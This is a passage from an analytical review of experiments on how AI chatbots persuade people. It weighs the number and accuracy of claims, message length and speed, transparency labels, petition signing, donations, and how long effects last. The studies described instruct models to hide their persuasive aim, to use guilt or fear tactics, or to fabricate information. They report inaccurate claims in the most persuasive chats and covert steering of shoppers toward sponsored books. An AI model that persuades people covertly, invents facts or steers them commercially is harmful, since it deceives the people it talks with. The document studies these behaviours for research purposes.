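A researcher who compared only a factual chatbot (15 claims, no stories) with a storytelling one (5 claims) would correctly find the factual one more persuasive, by 9 points to 8. But the researcher would miss that stories add 2 points at either number of claims, and that the most persuasive chatbot uses both. Most of the eight instructions in the UK study allow only this kind of comparison. The mega instruction comes closest to combining many claims with stories, but in the third experiment it produced little more than half as many claims as the information instruction, so its lower score doesn't show that stories add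 nothing to facts.

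## Whether the number, length or accuracy of claims does the persuading

A chatbot that makes more factual claims usually also writes more words, produces them faster than a person could type, seems better informed and makes more errors. Any of these could explain why higher information density goes with larger attitude shifts. In the 2026 comparison with human experts, for example, the AI models' replies were more than five times as long as the elite debaters' and arrived in under a second, compared with about 95 seconds for the debaters. The AI won, but it differed from the debaters in length, speed and number of claims at once.

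### An AI held to human speed and length

Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested an AI that had to write at a debater's pace. In their second experiment, a computer assigned participants to the usual AI, the restricted AI, or elite debaters who had just received coaching. Software delayed each of the restricted AI's messages by about 92 seconds, with some random variation.

Length was harder to control, because models told to write about 51 words often wrote too many or too few. The researchers corrected for this by giving each model a new target every day:

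next target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already finished. If a model has averaged 60 words over the first 40 percent of its conversations, the next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words. Individual messages could still be too long or too short, but the overall average was 55 words.

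| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Turns | Claims per conversation | Persuasion compared with the usual AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual AI | 294 | under 1 | 6.5 | about 37 | |
| Restricted AI | 55 | 92 | 6.4 | about 12 | −4.2 points |
| Coached debaters | 59 | 110 | 4.7 | about 4.6 | −4.1 points |

(The debaters' 4.6 claims follow from the reported increase of about 1.6 claims, or 54 percent.)

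The restriction reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points (95 percent interval 2.8 to 5.5) and left it level with the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6). Because the restriction was assigned at random, the reduction can be attributed to it. People stayed for as many turns as with the unrestricted AI, so early exits do not explain the reduction.

It is less clear which part of the restriction mattered. Participants read about 350 words from the restricted AI and about 1,900 from the usual one, based on multiplying words by turns. Those using the restricted AI also spent roughly ten minutes waiting for replies, which may have bored them or given them time to think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that long, rapid messages may give people less chance to evaluate claims and argue back.

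Participants' ratings of their partner favour an explanation based on information. The restriction lowered ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much participants learned by about 11.8 points each on a 100-point scale. Ratings of feeling understood and of enjoyment fell by 6.8 and 6.4 points, and participants rated the restricted AI 7.5 points more human-like. A restriction that mainly irritated people should have lowered enjoyment most. But participants gave these ratings after the conversation, and someone who has not changed their mind will probably say that the arguments were weak.

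The number of claims alone doesn't explain the results well. The earlier comparison between AI and uncoached debaters implies about 1.3 points of persuasion for each doubling of claims. At that rate, going from 37 claims to 12 should have reduced persuasion by 2.1 points, half of the actual loss. The restricted AI also made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters, which should have put it about 1.8 points ahead, slightly more than the interval allows. These two groups wrote messages of similar length at a similar pace and were equally persuasive, as one would expect if length or speed mattered more than claims.

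The tie has other possible explanations. The debaters may have chosen better claims, or GPT-4o may have missed some claims in the debaters' terse sentences. Testing the parts of the restriction separately would take more conditions, such as an AI that sends its usual long messages after a 92-second delay, or one that sends short messages at once. If the delay alone didn't make the AI less persuasive, that would rule out speed as an explanation but still leave open whether words or claims matter.

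### Words against claims

Hackenburg and colleagues also entered the number of words and the number of claims in the same regression. Claims had the stronger association with persuasion, even though the coder's errors in counting them should have shifted some of that association to words, which a computer counts perfectly.

The regression still relies on differences that nobody randomized. A persuader who makes many claims in few words may also be clearer or know the subject better. Researchers could test the effect of length directly by having a model present the same ten claims in 200 words to some people and 600 words to others.

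Coaching increased the number of claims debaters made much more than the length of their messages. Forty-three of the original 56 debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could also read the AI's instructions and their own past conversations, marked with how far each participant's attitude had moved. Afterwards, they made 54 percent more claims per conversation but wrote only 19 percent more words per message, and their gain of 1.0 point in persuasiveness was not significant.

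That result cannot show whether words or claims did the persuading, because it fits both explanations. The expected gain from the additional claims is about 0.8 points. The same kind of calculation for words predicts about 0.5 points, because the AI's messages were 5.4 times as long as the debaters' and its advantage was 4.6 points. The comparison also uses the same people before and after coaching, so it includes any gain from practice, and the 13 who did not return may have been less motivated.

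Human persuaders also reported which approach they had relied on most. In 71 percent of their conversations they named stories, their partner's values or open questions with reflective listening, and these conversations were about as persuasive as those in which they relied mostly on facts. Claims could still matter, because someone typing 54 words at a time can add only a few by focusing on facts, whereas a model such as GPT-4.5 adds more than a dozen.

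The AI's advantage may also come from sounding certain. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* suggests that Claude beat human persuaders partly by expressing more conviction. In the 2026 comparison, however, the AI used fewer words like "absolutely" or "definitely" than the humans did. It also hedged less, but adjusting for all of these markers did not reduce its advantage. A model may still seem like an expert because it has a figure ready for every question, which counting words that express certainty would not capture.

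### Whether false claims help

In the 2025 UK study, the most persuasive conditions often produced the least accurate claims. The table shows the four models in the third experiment. The first number in each cell is for the seven instructions other than the one to use information, taken together, and the second is for that one.

| Model | Claims per conversation | Percent of claims accurate | Persuasive effect (points) |
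|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90 → 84 | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82 → 72 | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 9.4 → 27.8 | 78 → 62 | 11.8 → 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73 → 45 | 9.0 → 11.8 |

In every row, the information instruction raised the number of claims and the persuasive effect, and lowered accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues also picked out the 500 conversations that machine learning predicted would be the most persuasive. These moved people by 15.9 points and contained 22.5 claims on average, 30 percent of them inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, 16 percent of them inaccurate. These 500 therefore averaged nearly seven inaccurate claims each, compared with about one in an ordinary conversation.

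That pattern has two possible explanations. False claims might persuade better than true ones, perhaps because a model can fabricate the statistic its argument needs. If so, making a model more accurate would make it less persuasive. Alternatively, false claims might just be a side effect of making many claims, because a model that has to produce thirty facts runs out of ones it can state accurately. In that case, a model with a larger supply of accurate facts could be just as persuasive without the errors.

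Under the information instruction, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3 both made about 16 accurate claims per conversation. Grok-3 also made about 19 inaccurate claims, compared with about 6 for GPT-4.5, yet it was 3.7 points less persuasive. The two models differ in other ways, so the additional errors may not have caused Grok-3's weaker result, but they evidently did not give it an advantage.

In a more direct test from the same study, researchers told Llama 3.1 405B, a large open-source model, to use fabricated information. The model was 0.73 points less persuasive than under the ordinary information instruction, with an interval from −1.74 to 0.28. This is weak evidence about whether lying helps, because the model barely followed the instruction. The share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points, or one extra false claim in every four conversations of ten claims each. A change that small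 could hardly have affected persuasion much in either direction.

Hackenburg and colleagues also regressed each condition's persuasive effect on its total number of claims and its number of inaccurate claims. With the total included, the coefficient for inaccurate claims measures the difference between the effect of an inaccurate claim and that of an accurate one. In the third experiment, an accurate claim added 0.31 points and the difference was −0.30 (−0.51 to −0.08), so an inaccurate claim added practically nothing. In the second experiment, the difference was −0.35, with an interval that included zero.

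The first round of the first experiment gave a much larger difference, −3.45 points, but this is probably due to differences between the models. The smallest model, which hardly persuaded anyone, also got only 40 percent of its claims right.

In the 2026 comparison with human experts, by contrast, accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. The number of accurate claims also predicted the differences between conditions less well (R² of 0.75) than the number of all claims did (0.89). The prediction should get worse if people respond to false claims as much as to true ones, because counting only the true ones leaves out part of what moved them.

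The two studies therefore disagree about whether a false claim persuades as well as a true one, but neither found that it persuades better. The 2026 result may understate the difference in persuasiveness between true and false claims, because the fact-checking model sometimes puts a true claim in the false group or a false one in the true group. The cutoff between the groups is also somewhat arbitrary. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, which used the same fact-checking procedure, 284 of the 545 claims counted as inaccurate scored exactly 50, the highest score in that category.

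Participants apparently could not tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Both kinds were equally strongly associated with feeling that they had learned a lot, and a persuader's error rate had almost no relation to whether participants thought the persuader had made things up. Few people can check a figure about hospital waiting times in the middle of a chat, so a false figure may well persuade them if it sounds plausible.

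Accuracy can also improve without a visible loss of persuasion. In the UK study, training open-source models on earlier successful conversations raised the share of accurate claims by 4.9 percentage points and left persuasion about the same (+0.26 points, not significant). The newer chatbot in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* got nearly 96 percent of its claims right, and participants who saw no special notice moved 12.6 points toward its position. The study measured this change from before to after the chat, without a neutral control group, on 60 issues the researchers had chosen because persuasion had worked well on them. The result can't be compared directly with the 2025 results, but it is evidence against the idea that large shifts depend on falsehoods.

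A cleaner experiment would check every claim before the participant sees it. In one condition, the software would delete claims that fail the check, and in the other it would delete the same number of claims at random. Both groups would read the same number of claims, but the claims would differ in accuracy, and researchers would not have to instruct a model to make false claims.

### Three reasons why more claims might persuade more

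Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible reasons why the number of claims might matter, and say that their data cannot distinguish between them. Each claim may add a little to the persuasive effect. More claims may make it more likely that one of them suits the reader. Or people may take the sheer number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong.

If each claim adds a little, most people's attitudes should shift by a modest amount. Removing any claim should reduce persuasion, and removing a better claim should reduce it more. Claims that people already know should add less. Someone who weighs every piece of evidence would behave roughly this way.

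If persuasion depends on a single claim changing a person's mind, a persuader who makes more claims is more likely to succeed. Suppose each claim has a 5 percent chance of changing a person's mind. The chance that at least one of n claims works is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 14 percent for 3 claims, 46 percent for 12 and 85 percent for 37. On this account, some people should move a lot and others hardly at all, and those who moved should be able to name the claim that persuaded them. A persuader who knew which claim would work could use it alone.

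On this account, personalization should therefore help, but it added less than half a point in the UK study. The models may have been bad at predicting which claim would work, since a person's age and party don't indicate which fact about housing would surprise them.

If people treat the number of claims as a cue, ten weak claims should persuade nearly as well as ten strong ones, mainly among people who know or care little about the issue. Attitudes based on this cue should also fade sooner. The UK study contains some evidence that content matters more than a pure version of this account predicts. The instruction to stress social norms produced about as many claims as the debate instruction but persuaded people less.

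In the 2026 study, the AI's advantage over humans was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among people who knew more. Less knowledgeable people may rely more on cues, but more of the claims are also new to them, so either could explain the difference. The finding that false claims worked about as well as true ones also fits two explanations. People may only count claims, or they may weigh each one carefully but have no way of checking it.

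An experiment could separate the three by randomizing how many claims each participant reads and how strong they are, using a fixed pool of claims that other people had already rated for strength. If strength makes no difference, participants are using the number of claims as a cue. If strength does matter, the researchers could compare five claims chosen at random with the five that had most impressed people with similar views. A large advantage for the latter would suggest that persuasion depends on finding the right claim.

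### Whether this is rational persuasion

Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, is optimistic about the 2026 results. In a commentary quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters*, he writes that if fact-based persuasion works, "that is good news for human reasonableness, not bad". This view is reasonable, because people who responded only to flattery or group loyalty would be much easier to manipulate, and when a chatbot has to offer reasons, its audience can at least examine them.

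But "fact-based" here describes only the form of the claims, since false ones count too. How rational the process is depends partly on which of the three explanations is right. Someone who weighs each claim on its merits is reasoning well even if a few claims turn out to be false. Someone impressed by the number of claims is using a rule that works reasonably well with people, because a person who can give nine reasons for a policy has usually studied it. The rule is less reliable with a language model, which can give nine reasons for or against almost anything. In the UK study the models argued for a politically balanced set of positions, so participants could learn very little from the number of claims about which policies were good.

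The experiment in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* bears on this more directly. All 1,500 participants talked with the same chatbot, which had instructions to persuade with evidence and to hide that aim. One group saw no notice, a second saw a label saying the content was AI-generated, and a third saw the label and a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. The system running the chatbot received no information about which group a participant was in.

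| What participants saw | Claims per message | Percent of claims accurate | Attitude change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No notice | 2.00 | 96.3 | 12.6 |
| AI label | 1.98 | 95.6 | 13.1 |
| AI label and instructions | 2.04 | 95.2 | 6.3 |

The label made no difference, which is unsurprising because 98 percent of the people who saw no notice already knew they were talking to an AI. Reading the instructions cut the attitude change in half, although this group received just as many claims per message, with about the same accuracy. They also stayed slightly longer, so they read about nine claims each, compared with eight in the group without a notice. The effect of a claim therefore depends heavily on what people believe about the speaker's purpose.

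Becoming more sceptical is a sensible response to learning that someone has orders to present one side and hide the fact. The participants reported arguing back more in their heads but were hardly any angrier, so they don't seem to have rejected the claims out of annoyance. If their scepticism was justified, about half of the shift in the other two groups depended on people not knowing something relevant. Akbulut and colleagues count persuasion as rational only if it survives the listener's examination, so that half would fail their standard even though nearly all of the claims were true. The remaining 6.3 points are more plausibly the result of rational persuasion, though some of that shift may be ordinary drift, which the experiment can't separate out because every group talked with a persuasive chatbot.

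## Whether the findings hold for actions and over time

A tactic that changes opinions may not change actions, because the people whose opinions move are often far from acting. Suppose two chatbots each talk with 1,000 opponents of a petition and 1,000 supporters who haven't signed it. The first chatbot gives facts, which raise the opponents' average support from 2 to 3.5 on a 7-point scale and leave the supporters' at 6. Overall average support rises by 0.75 points, but nobody signs. The second chatbot helps people plan when to sign. Support stays the same, but 250 supporters sign. A researcher who measured only support would recommend facts, even though planning produced all the signatures.

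### Real petitions

Hackenburg and colleagues measured both outcomes in two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, in September 2025 and March 2026. Each participant received one of eight real petitions, on topics such as voting reform and facial recognition. They then talked for about seven minutes with a model instructed to get them to sign without revealing that aim. Participants counted as having signed only if they submitted their name and email address on a separate website. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

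The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. The first experiment had 15 conditions, with five models each given three kinds of instruction. The model gave facts about the petition's issue, gave facts about the organization behind it, or followed an instruction drawn at random from a pool of 200. Facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for the random instructions. But the two raised signing by almost the same amount, 12 and 13 points.

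The second experiment compared eight strategies, with about 1,000 people each.

| Strategy | What the model had to do | Effect on signing (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined | Choose freely among the other seven | 23.7 |
| Implementation intentions | Help the person plan when, where and how to act | 21.2 |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a pledge in small steps | 20.6 |
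| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and outrage | about 19 (average of these four) |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | |
| Anticipated regret | Have the person imagine regretting not acting | |
| Impact information | Show what individual actions achieve | |
| Issue information | Give facts and expert findings about the issue | 16.2 |

(The average of about 19 follows from the overall effect and the four published figures.)

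Issue information was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the weakest for getting signatures. But it still had more than two thirds of the combined strategy's effect on signing, and in the first experiment it did about as well as the random instructions. There is therefore better evidence that issue information has no special advantage for getting signatures than that it is a poor choice. The combined strategy led planning by only 2.5 points, a difference that chance could easily produce with groups of this size.

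The strategy used mattered much less for signing than for attitudes. Effects on support for the petition ranged from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations, and some strategies had no detectable effect. This may be because several strategies directed the conversation toward signing, which may do little to change someone's opinion of the issue.

### How much 15 or eight conditions can show

Hackenburg and colleagues also correlated the outcomes across conditions. After the conversation, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much new information they learned, which gives a rough measure of how informative each condition was.

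| Correlation between | First experiment (15 conditions) | Second experiment (8 conditions) |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on support and effect on signing | 0.05 (−0.47 to 0.55) | 0.18 (−0.60 to 0.79) |
| Learning and effect on support | 0.87 (0.65 to 0.96) | 0.85 (0.36 to 0.97) |
| Learning and effect on signing | −0.15 (−0.62 to 0.39) | −0.16 (−0.78 to 0.61) |

The 95 percent intervals use the standard formula for a correlation and count each condition as one observation. They are probably too narrow for the first experiment, because conditions that share a model or an instruction are not fully independent.

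The first row is weak evidence that effects on attitudes and actions are unrelated. The first experiment's results are compatible with a correlation of 0.5, and the second's with almost any correlation. Sampling error also pulls the observed correlations toward zero. Each condition in the first experiment had about 430 people, so each estimated effect on signing could be off by roughly 4 points in either direction. If the true effects differed by only a few points, that error would hide most of a real correlation.

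Noise is less of a problem in the second experiment. The test for differences between the eight strategies gave a chi-squared value of 22.4, compared with about 7 expected by chance. This suggests that roughly two thirds of the variance in the strategies' estimated effects on signing reflects real differences between them. If their true effects on signing and on attitudes were perfectly correlated, the observed correlation would therefore still be about 0.8. It was 0.18, which makes a perfect correlation unlikely but is compatible with a moderate one.

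The difference between the second and third rows is more convincing. In the first experiment, the two intervals don't overlap, even though both correlations use the same conditions and the same ratings of learning. More informative conversations were associated with larger effects on attitudes, but not with larger effects on signing.

### Persuading the unconvinced and mobilizing supporters

Hackenburg and colleagues explain the split by distinguishing persuasion from mobilization. In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who had. Supporters have less room to rise on a 7-point scale, but a robustness check suggested this did not explain the pattern.

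If this explanation is right, the best tactic depends on the audience as well as the outcome. In Lin and colleagues' US election experiment, the chatbot was supposed to direct calls to vote at people who already favoured its candidate, and these calls did not predict attitude change. They might appear much more effective in a study that measured who voted.

Results can also differ between actions. Akbulut and colleagues compared people who talked with a one-sided AI about public policy with people who read one-sided cards. The AI made people more willing to sign a petition but not detectably more willing to donate part of their bonus to a related organization. In a similar experiment on investing, the AI made people more willing to stake their bonus on their chosen portfolio but not detectably more willing to consult a financial adviser.

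Their policy experiment also tests whether manipulation affects action. One version of the model was told to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to guilt or fear, and the other had the same goal without those instructions. Manipulative cues appeared in 30.3 percent of the first version's responses and 8.8 percent of the second's, but willingness to sign did not differ significantly. Because a computer assigned the versions, this comparison avoids the problem that a model may put more pressure on people who resist. The experiment could still have missed a moderate effect. The second version was also told not to deceive, so the two differed in more than the number of cues.

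The petition measure in that study is partly a measure of belief, because participants saw a petition that matched their final opinion. People the model failed to convince therefore could not sign the petition it favoured. In the UK experiments, by contrast, people could sign a petition they still had doubts about, or refuse one they agreed with.

### Donations, and participants' ratings of tactics

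In the last experiment of their comparison of AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 against 18 canvassers from a fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They told Claude to use impact information, meaning concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After a text conversation with Claude or a canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

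Compared with a control group, Claude raised donations by 21.3 percent of the bonus and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 percent, a difference of 14.7 percentage points (95 percent interval 11.3 to 18.1). Claude increased both the share of people who gave and the average gift among those who gave.

Concrete facts about impact therefore worked well as part of Claude's approach, but the experiment doesn't show that they caused the difference. Claude wasn't tested with any other strategy, and it presumably also wrote faster and at greater length than the canvassers, as the AI did in the earlier experiments. The petition experiments did randomize the strategy, and in those, impact information did better than issue information but worse than planning or commitments. This is a reason to doubt that impact information was decisive here, although it might work better for donations than for signatures.

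Participants also rated their partner on 14 statements about the seven tactics from the petition experiments, excluding the combined strategy. Claude scored higher than the canvassers on all 14. The largest gaps were for planning (15.0 points) and commitments (12.6), ahead of impact information (10.3). Taken at face value, the ratings suggest that planning and commitments, which Claude was not instructed to use, were mostly responsible for its advantage.

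A general feeling of having been convinced could produce this result. Suppose Claude and the canvassers help people plan equally often, but anyone who feels convinced rates their partner 20 points higher on every statement. If Claude convinces 60 percent of people and the canvassers 30 percent, Claude will score 0.3 × 20 = 6 points higher on planning and on every other statement. Correlating each person's ratings with their donation would not rule this out, because people who felt convinced would give more and report more of every tactic. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that the ratings record how people perceived their partner, not which strategies the partner used.

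This is a worse form of the leakage that can affect a model coder, because a researcher can hide the participant's replies and donation from a coder but can't make participants forget how the conversation affected them.

Ratings are more useful for checking whether an instruction worked. In the petition experiments, participants generally gave each strategy its highest rating for the tactic it was meant to use, so people notice what a chatbot is doing. The combined strategy scored high on nearly every tactic and also gained the most signatures. It may have succeeded by using many tactics, or people may have rated it highly on everything because it convinced them. Coding the transcripts without access to the outcomes would help separate these explanations.

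### Tactics and the choice of a product

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) linked coded tactics to people's choice of a book that they expected to receive. The 2,012 participants were e-book readers, and a randomly selected fifth of the books on offer counted as sponsored. With an ordinary search page, 22.4 percent of participants chose a sponsored book. The share was 61.2 percent with a chatbot instructed to promote those books, and 40.7 percent when the chatbot also had to hide its aim.

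Three language models scored every book description in the persuasive chats for 11 tactics, and a tactic counted as present only if all three agreed. For each conversation, Salvi and colleagues calculated how much more the chatbot had used a tactic to promote the sponsored books than to promote the others. This difference is a better measure than a simple count because it doesn't automatically rise when a talkative shopper prompts longer descriptions of every book.

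Making the other books look less appealing predicted whether readers chose a sponsored book better than praising the sponsored books did. The strongest predictor was adding caveats about the other books, followed by describing them flatly, and then by linking the sponsored books to the reader's tastes. Lavish praise had no clear association with their choices, but the chatbot praised sponsored books in almost every conversation, so there was little variation to analyse.

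Salvi and colleagues used these associations to explain why the chatbot that hid its aim was 20.5 points less effective. They multiplied the fall in each tactic by its association with choosing a sponsored book. The published figures give these approximate contributions for the three strongest tactics:

| Tactic | Fall in use when hiding the aim | Association with sponsored choice (points) | Contribution (points) |
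|---|---|---|---|
| Caveats about other books | 0.17 | 20.9 | 3.6 |
| Flat descriptions of other books | 0.34 | 18.9 | 6.4 |
| Links to the reader's tastes | 0.32 | 11.8 | 3.8 |

All 11 tactics together accounted for 11.8 of the 20.5 points, since some of the others had small effects in the opposite direction.

The first column of numbers shows causal effects, because a computer assigned which chatbot had to hide its aim. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that the second column does not, because shoppers influence the descriptions they get. For example, a shopper who asks for more about an unsponsored book will get a fuller description of it and will probably choose it, even if the description has no effect on the choice.

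The chatbots changed which book people chose but not how much they wanted it. When offered $1 instead of their book, 30 to 39 percent of people in each condition kept the book, and the differences between conditions were not significant. A tactic that steers a choice between free books may therefore do little to increase spending.

### How much remains after weeks or months

A signature or donation remains even if the person later loses interest, but most votes take place long after a conversation, so an effect must last to influence them. In the 2025 UK study, Hackenburg and colleagues re-contacted participants after one month and analysed those who had talked with GPT-4o. In one round of conversations, 36 percent of the immediate effect on attitudes remained, and in the other, 42 percent.

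The 2026 comparison with human experts had a longer follow-up, in which 2,782 participants rated their attitudes again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among these participants, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). The AI had kept about 14 percent of its effect (3 to 26 percent). Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and neither Claude nor the canvassers still had a detectable effect on giving.

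Effects on attitudes probably don't fade at a constant rate. If an effect lost 60 percent of its remaining size every month, only about 0.01 percent of it would be left after ten months. Either most of the fading happens early, or the conversations in the 2026 study had more lasting effects than those in the 2025 study. The two studies used different models and issues, so we can't tell which explanation is right by comparing them.

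Smaller studies also suggest that some effects last for weeks. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports an experiment with about 50 people in which a chatbot's effect on moral judgments was at least as large two weeks later as it was immediately after the interaction. The two-week result was barely statistically significant with two outliers removed, so it is weak evidence that such effects don't fade.

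### Repeating the argument

A chatbot that people use every day could repeat its argument before the effect wears off. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 people who used a custom-built assistant. For eight weeks, one group's assistant argued against their view of a universal basic income whenever there was a natural opening in a conversation. Another group used an ordinary assistant and then had a single openly persuasive conversation about it.

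The repeated hints moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations and the single conversation by 0.36. Four in ten people in the repeated-hints group never encountered the subject, but this explains only part of the gap, because the estimated effect on people who received the argument was only 0.068.

Velez and colleagues suggest that a passing mention is a much weaker treatment than a sustained, information-dense conversation. The sentences that mentioned a basic income totaled a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive one. Their explanation fits the finding that attitudes move more when a chatbot makes more claims. But they measured the effect of the openly persuasive conversation immediately, whereas the passing mentions could have come weeks before the final survey, so fading could also explain part of the difference in attitude change.

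Some of the data suggest that the effect of the hints fades over time. The effect was 0.099 among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the seven days before it. These groups depend on what people chose to talk about, so the comparison isn't causal. Asking some participants about a basic income a week after the open conversation would have been a better test.

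### Whether some tactics last longer

None of these follow-ups establishes that one tactic's effects last longer than another's. In the 2026 study, every AI model that argued about policy was given the same instruction to provide information, so the only comparison is between AI and human persuaders, who made far fewer claims. If participants had merely been impressed by the number of claims, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the human persuaders', and Hackenburg and colleagues note that it didn't. But the human persuaders could have kept anywhere from none to 26 percent of their effect, so the comparison can't rule out a difference in either direction.

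The eight instructions in the 2025 UK study allow a better test, because a computer assigned them before the conversation. Immediately afterward, the information instruction had changed attitudes by 3.8 points more than deep canvassing. If both effects faded to 40 percent of their original size, the difference after a month would be about 1.5 points. Reliably detecting that difference would take about 1,700 returning participants per instruction, because attitudes vary so much between people. Detecting the smaller difference between information and the basic instruction would take nearly 5,000 per instruction.
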